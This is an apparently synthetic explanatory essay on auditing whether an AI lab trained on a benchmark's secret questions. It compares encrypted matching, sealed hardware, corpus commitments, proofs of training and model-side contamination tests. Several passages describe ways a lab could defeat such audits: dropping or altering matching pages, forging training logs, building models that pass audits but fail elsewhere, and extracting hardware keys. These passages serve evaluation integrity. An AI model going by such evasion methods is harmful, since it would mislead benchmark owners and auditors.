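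If a contamination check does extra work whenever it finds a match, a lab that operates the machine can easily learn which pages contain test questions, because it knows which page it is sending at any moment and can time the program. It could then run a dictionary attack by sending pages of guesses, without waiting for the official result. The program should therefore do the same work for every window, whether or not it matches. Duddu and He take a similar precaution by having their model read every record in turn, instead of only the relevant ones, when it searches a private database.

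Physical access makes attacks easier. In 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from Intel server chips with a cheap probe between the processor and its memory. The attack worked because these chips, like AMD's, encrypt memory deterministically. Someone with a stolen signing key can pass off an ordinary computer as a sealed one and read everything sent to it. A lab would probably prefer to keep the machine in its own building so that the corpus never leaves, but the benchmark's owner should insist on a building that the lab doesn't control.

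The table compares these methods with deterministic tags under a shared key. With all of them, the owner also depends on the lab to supply its real corpus.

| Method | Whom the two sides must trust | Cost in the running example | What still leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic tags, shared key | The lab, not to test guesses | 12 core-days | Matching passages, to the lab, and any question that it can guess |
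| Blinded tags, key with the owner or an auditor | The key holder, not to test guesses | About 95 core-years, 290 TB each way | Matching passages, to the lab, and guesses hidden among its ten trillion requests |
| Set intersection, filter from the lab | The owner, to ask only about its questions | About 12 core-days, 40 TB download | Which of up to 24,000 chosen windows are in the corpus, to the owner |
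| Set intersection, two servers | The owner, as above, and the two servers, not to collude | About 12 core-days, perhaps 1.3 TB of setup data | The same as with the filter |
| Set intersection, homomorphic encryption | The owner, as above | At least 44 days on 24 threads | The same as with the filter |
| Sealed hardware, count only | The chip maker and whoever has physical access | About four days on one machine | The count, and whatever side channels reveal |
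| Language model in sealed hardware | The same, and the model, not to repeat private text | Not measured at this scale | The model's output, and whatever side channels reveal |

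## What a match or a clean result proves

Each side in the encrypted test writes its own list. Encryption can hide both lists, but it can't prove that the lab's list covers everything the model was trained on, or that the owner's list contains real benchmark questions. Even the strictest cryptographic protocols, which force both sides to compute correctly, let each side choose its input.

### False inputs

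A lab that wants a clean result can leave out the pages that would match, which are too small a part of the corpus for anyone to notice the difference in size. It can also change every 13th word just before tagging, so that nothing matches, or tag last year's corpus, which it collected before the questions existed.

Honest labs can make similar mistakes. A lab typically trains a model first on web text, then on smaller sets of questions with worked answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned good grades. If an engineer tags only the web text, the test misses any benchmark file in the later stages.

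The owner can cheat by submitting text that has nothing to do with the benchmark. The 24,000 tags could stand for one sentence from each of 24,000 newspaper articles, and the matches would show which articles the lab had collected. To catch this, the lab can ask an auditor to read a random sample of the questions and recompute their tags. If a fifth of the 500 questions are fake, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one fake. If only five are fake, the chance is below 20%, but the owner then has only 240 windows for probing the lab's data.

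### Committing to the corpus before seeing the key

A lab can't quietly remove pages after seeing the matches if it has already *committed* to its corpus. A commitment fixes a text without revealing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a version in which someone hashes the text together with a random number and publishes the result. The random number stops others from testing guesses at the text, and nobody can feasibly produce a different text that gives the same hash.

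For a whole corpus, the lab would use a *Merkle tree*. With four documents, it hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. To prove later that document 3 was in the corpus, the lab shows the document, h₄ and the combined hash of h₁ and h₂, and anyone can recompute the root. If documents average 500 words, the running example has 20 billion of them. The root is still only 32 bytes, and proving that a document was in the corpus takes 35 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

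With a shared key, the test could then run as follows:

1. The lab builds a tree over all its training data and gives the root to the owner and an auditor.
2. The owner releases the key and the benchmark's tags.
3. The lab tags every document, builds a second tree over the tags, and reports the matches.
4. The auditor picks documents at random. The lab opens each one together with its tags, and the auditor recomputes the tags.

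If the lab received the key before committing to its training data, it could find and delete the matching pages, then commit to the rest. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in schemes that certify a secret model's accuracy or fairness. A company that sees the audit data before committing to a model can design its training data so that the model behaves well in the audit and badly elsewhere. One of the paper's models scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable.

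The spot checks in step 4 catch careless or widespread cheating. If the lab tagged 1% of its documents wrongly, 300 random checks would find an example with 95% probability. But if it altered only the 500 documents containing the questions, 300 checks would have about a 1 in 130,000 chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to open 120 million documents. A program in sealed hardware could do better by computing the root from the same text it searches, which would tie the result to the committed corpus.

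Even then, the lab might have committed to a corpus that it had already cleaned, or that it never used for this model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that a record like this shows that nobody has changed the data since, but doesn't show that the training happened as claimed. That would require proof that every step of training used only the committed data, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) lists among its research directions.

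### Showing that the corpus produced the model

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this without repeating the whole training run. The lab gives a trusted verifier its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training).

1. Before training, the lab hashes every document, then hashes all the results together with a short random number. The final hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
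2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. Models briefly overfit to text they have just seen, so they predict it better than similar text held out of training.
3. The verifier retrains a few stretches of the run and compares the resulting weights with the lab's checkpoints.

The fixed order makes it hard to invent a false training history afterwards. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that without a fixed order, a developer can forge a training log that omits a particular example. The developer replaces each batch containing the example with another that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. This worked for at least 98.8% of the examples in one set of small images and 87.8% in another. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, removing a single example changes the order of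 all the data, so the forged log doesn't match the required order.

Testing 1% of the data for overfitting adds about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting the retraining in step 3. The tests are good at detecting data that the lab claims to have used but didn't. They are much worse at detecting data the lab secretly added, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about, and secret additions matter more for contamination. Retraining can expose an addition, but only if the verifier picks the stretch of training that included it.

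Choi and colleagues experimented with GPT-2, a small language model, and saved a checkpoint every 490 million tokens. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of the tokens between consecutive checkpoints. The running example's 500 questions come to about 39,000 tokens, or 0.008% of that interval, and would easily fit into a single training step. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions. They also exclude reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance, and they require the lab to show the verifier its data and weights, perhaps on an isolated computer that both sides trust.

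Later systems check individual steps. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the starting model, the data and the order of the batches in public commitments, so that a committee can replay parts of the run. In *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a program signs a record of every step that includes a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. The program also replays a random 1% of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower. An auditor with the final weights can query the record for a particular text without receiving the rest of the data.

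The replays should reliably catch a lab that spreads secret questions over many steps. If it hid one question in each of 500 steps, the chance of replaying at least one of those steps would be over 99%. The chance would fall to 1% if it put all 500 questions in one step, or about 10% if it repeated that step ten times. The practical version also assumes that the lab can't tamper with the signing program, which runs on the lab's own machines.

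### Proving the training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle settle the matter without an auditor seeing the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, which comes closest to what a benchmark owner needs. The lab commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request any calculation on the committed data and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. One such calculation could count the windows that the data shares with a benchmark.

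These proofs are difficult to use because they require so much computation. They work with whole numbers, whereas language models use decimals and functions such as exponentials. *Bits under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) estimates that imitating ordinary decimal arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower, so developers first convert the model to simpler numbers. Proving a training run also means proving every update to the weights, not just the model's answers.

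*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares how much computation several earlier systems need and proposes a proof that needs much less but has a narrower aim. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) provides proofs of training for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model.

| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
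| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkPoT (2023) | Logistic regression, 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, after an hour to commit | Training |
| ZkAudit (2024) | Image model, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes per step | Training |
| Kaizen (2024) | Image model, 10.1 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | Training |
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters for language models | 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens | Training of the adapters |
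| Liang and colleagues | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds | The model's loss on chosen text |
| Liang and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | The model's loss on chosen text |

At 15 minutes a step, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take half a year, even if the model were as small as Kaizen's. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that takes under a second per step for 10 million parameters, but they still consider the approach too slow to be practical. At 17 seconds per 2,048 tokens, which is the rate for adapters rather than a full model, the running example's corpus would take one prover more than 3,000 years.

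Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving nothing about how the lab trained the model. The lab commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the lab proves how well the model predicts it. They calculate the proof times by adding up measurements of a model's main operations. An auditor could use this method to check a benchmark score. The questions would stay secret until the lab committed to the model, but the lab would then see them, so their owner could no longer rely on them to test the next model.

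*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model to an approved dataset without proving each training step, and so produces proofs in under a second. The proof is meant to show that the model used the approved data. A benchmark owner needs to know that the lab used nothing else, which is harder to show. Reuel and colleagues' list of problems for future research includes verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset.

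### Assessors inside the labs

A person with enough access could check much of this directly. The evaluator METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR.

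Access to a model doesn't automatically include its training data. An owner who wants to rely on such an assessor should first ask whether the agreement covers that data. If it does, the assessor could compare the committed data with the files the training program read, including files from later training stages. The assessor could also read the pages behind each match, which would help separate real leaks from quoted passages.

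### Testing the finished model

An owner can avoid relying on the lab's list by checking the model itself for signs of the questions, because a lab that leaves a file off the list can't easily remove what the model learned from that file. But the owner has to run the questions through the model, which reveals them to the lab unless sealed hardware hides them.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* tested three leading methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the correct answer was known. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The table gives the results for samples of 2,000 documents from the Pile, half of which the models had seen in training.

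| Method | What it looks for | Correct, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Dataset Inference | The model predicts the suspect texts better than similar texts it has never seen | 28 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but another model writes the comparison texts | 12 |
| CoDeC | Seeing another example from the dataset doesn't help the model's predictions, which suggests it already knows the dataset | 16 |

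CoDeC got half of these right by flagging everything. It can roughly identify the kinds of text a model has learned, but not which half of a dataset the developers trained it on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference can't write convincing comparison texts without far more text than a benchmark contains. It got 23 right when it had nearly all of each Pile dataset to learn from. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the seen and unseen texts were alike, but it often failed on real benchmarks, where they differed.

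*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* asks how many questions such a test needs. Let α be the share of questions that the model has seen. Let *e* be the gap between the average test scores of seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. To detect contamination 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the owner needs about

*m* = (2.486 / (α*e*))²

questions. With 500 questions and *e* = 1, the test can detect contamination only if the model has seen about 56 of them. Detecting a single leaked question in 500 would take a benchmark of 1.5 million questions with the same share leaked. The corpus test doesn't have this limit, since one copied question produces 48 matches however many others are clean.

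The value of *e* depends on how the questions leaked. In an experiment with a small model and four copies of each question, the gap was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with shuffled words. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace. So a model test can detect paraphrases, which the corpus test would miss, but it needs more of them than it would exact copies. For small samples, the formula also recommends too few questions. It did so in all nine settings that passed the paper's checks, where the real detection rate was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the exact test beforehand gave better estimates. A negative result therefore means little unless the owner knows how large a leak the test could have found.

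### Why a model test rarely counts as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that tests of this kind can't prove that a developer used a particular text. Proof requires knowing how often the test would flag that text in a model trained without it, which is the test's false-positive rate. Measuring this rate would mean training many such models, which an outsider can't do.

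Texts written after the training data was collected are a common but flawed comparison, because they also differ from the suspect texts in other ways, such as the events they mention. Filtering them until they resemble the suspect texts makes the test much weaker. Unpublished drafts are flawed too, because publishing a text can change what other people write, and a model may learn traces of the published text from their writing even if it wasn't trained on the original.

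The same objection seems to apply to tests meant to show that a model did not train on a dataset. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that two models' predictions for a dataset are more alike when neither has trained on it. Their test correctly identified unused datasets in every case they tried, but an outsider still can't measure its error rate for a closed model.

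Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions, and a benchmark owner could use all of them.

- **Random canaries.** Before using the lighthouse question, the owner picks the amount of oil at random from 1,000 workable amounts. Later, the owner measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 versions. If the owner's version comes first, the chance of this happening with a model that had no exposure to the question is at most 1 in 1,000. Unlike a canary string, the number is part of the question, so it would probably survive a paraphrase.
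- **Watermarks.** The owner writes the questions with a hidden statistical pattern, such as a preference for certain words, and checks whether the model has picked it up.
- **Extraction.** The owner gives the model the first half of a question, and the model continues it word for word. If a whole question has about 200 bits of surprisal, the second half has around 100, so a long exact continuation is almost impossible by luck.

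*CapBencher*, a 2026 method, also uses randomness, but it checks the model's score. The benchmark's author rewrites each question to allow several correct answers and picks one at random as the official answer. For example, the lighthouse question could ask for either the number of nights or one more than that, so both 20 and 21 are correct. A coin toss might then make 21 the official answer. With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model should get only about 250 out of 500. A score of 280 or more would happen by luck about once in 240 tries, so it strongly suggests the model has learned the official answers.

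The method doesn't depend on how the answers leaked and doesn't need the lab's corpus. But a weaker model can benefit from a leak without being detected. A model that can solve 60% of the questions would score about 150 without a leak. If it had memorized 100 official answers, it would score about 220, still below the ceiling. It would need to memorize about 186 to reach 280.

### Interpreting a match

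A match in the corpus test shows that the benchmark and the submitted data share some text. If an entire question matches and the owner wrote it from scratch, a leak is by far the most likely explanation. A few scattered matches could come from common phrases or a source that both texts quote.

A match doesn't show that the model memorized the question. The page containing it may have appeared only once among trillions of words, or without an answer. A match also doesn't show that the score rose. For example, the programming exercises that matched MixtureVitae don't seem to have raised the score of the model trained on it.

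To estimate how much a leak raised a model's score, the owner can compare the model's results on matched and unmatched questions with those of a model that can't have seen any of them. Suppose 50 of the 500 questions match, and the lab's model gets 45 of those right (90%) and 270 of the other 450 (60%). If an older model, trained before anyone wrote the questions, gets 44 and 260, the matched questions are just easier. If the older model gets 30 and 260, the leak may account for around 15 correct answers, or three percentage points of the total score. The estimate is rough, because the newer model may also have improved more on some kinds of question than on others.

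### Interpreting a clean result

A clean result rules out exact copies of the windows in the data the lab submitted, assuming the lab ran the test correctly and reported the result honestly. It doesn't rule out paraphrases, documents that the questions draw on, or copies in data the lab left out.

The owner can check that the test was working. Before the run, the owner and the lab can agree on some public pages that the lab says it used, and add 20 windows from those pages to the owner's list. If those windows don't match, the two sides' programs may have treated punctuation differently, or the lab may have altered its text or submitted the wrong corpus. A lab that removed only the pages with secret questions would still pass this check.

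### When the two tests disagree

OLMo 2 is a useful example because its developers publish its training data. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* used LLM Dataset Inference to test OLMo 2 for DROP, a reading test, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Each benchmark has a training set and a test set, and the developers had not used either training set.

The method used each test set as the unseen comparison and checked whether OLMo 2 predicted the training set unusually well. It did for both benchmarks in all three sizes of the model, and all six results were false alarms. A corpus test on the same data would have found no copy of either training set, though it might have matched some quoted passages.

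The corpus result is more credible here because the data is public. The model test has a false-alarm rate of 10% per result, so six independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in a million cases, and something other than chance must have caused them. They probably came from differences in style or difficulty between the two parts of each benchmark. An owner would have the same problem when comparing old secret questions with newer, harder ones. It would be safer to write 1,000 questions at the start, choose 500 at random for the benchmark and lock the rest away for comparison.

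The tests can also disagree in the other direction. LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect the training set of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, in every medical model that *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* checked. A search of those models' training data should easily find it.

When the corpus is secret, the owner can't assume that the corpus test is right. Suppose the test finds nothing, but the model ranks the owner's version of the lighthouse question first among 1,000, and does the same for two more questions with independently chosen numbers. The chance of all three happening without a leak is at most one in a billion. Either the corpus contained the questions in different words, or the lab trained on data it didn't submit. The owner should retire the questions and ask an auditor to examine the data from every stage of training.
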